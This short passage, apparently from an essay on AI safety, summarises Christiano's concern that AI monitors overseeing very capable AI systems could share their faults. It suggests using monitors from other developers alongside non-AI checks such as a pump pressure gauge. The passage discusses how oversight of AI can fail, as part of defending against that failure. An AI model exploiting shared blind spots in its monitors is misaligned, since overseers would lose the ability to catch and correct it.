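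Christiano foresaw that if AI systems become too sophisticated for people to supervise, other AI systems will have to supervise them, and those could develop the same faults. Using a monitor from a different developer would help, but the safest arrangement would also include checks that do not depend on AI, such as a pressure gauge that a worker reads at the pump.
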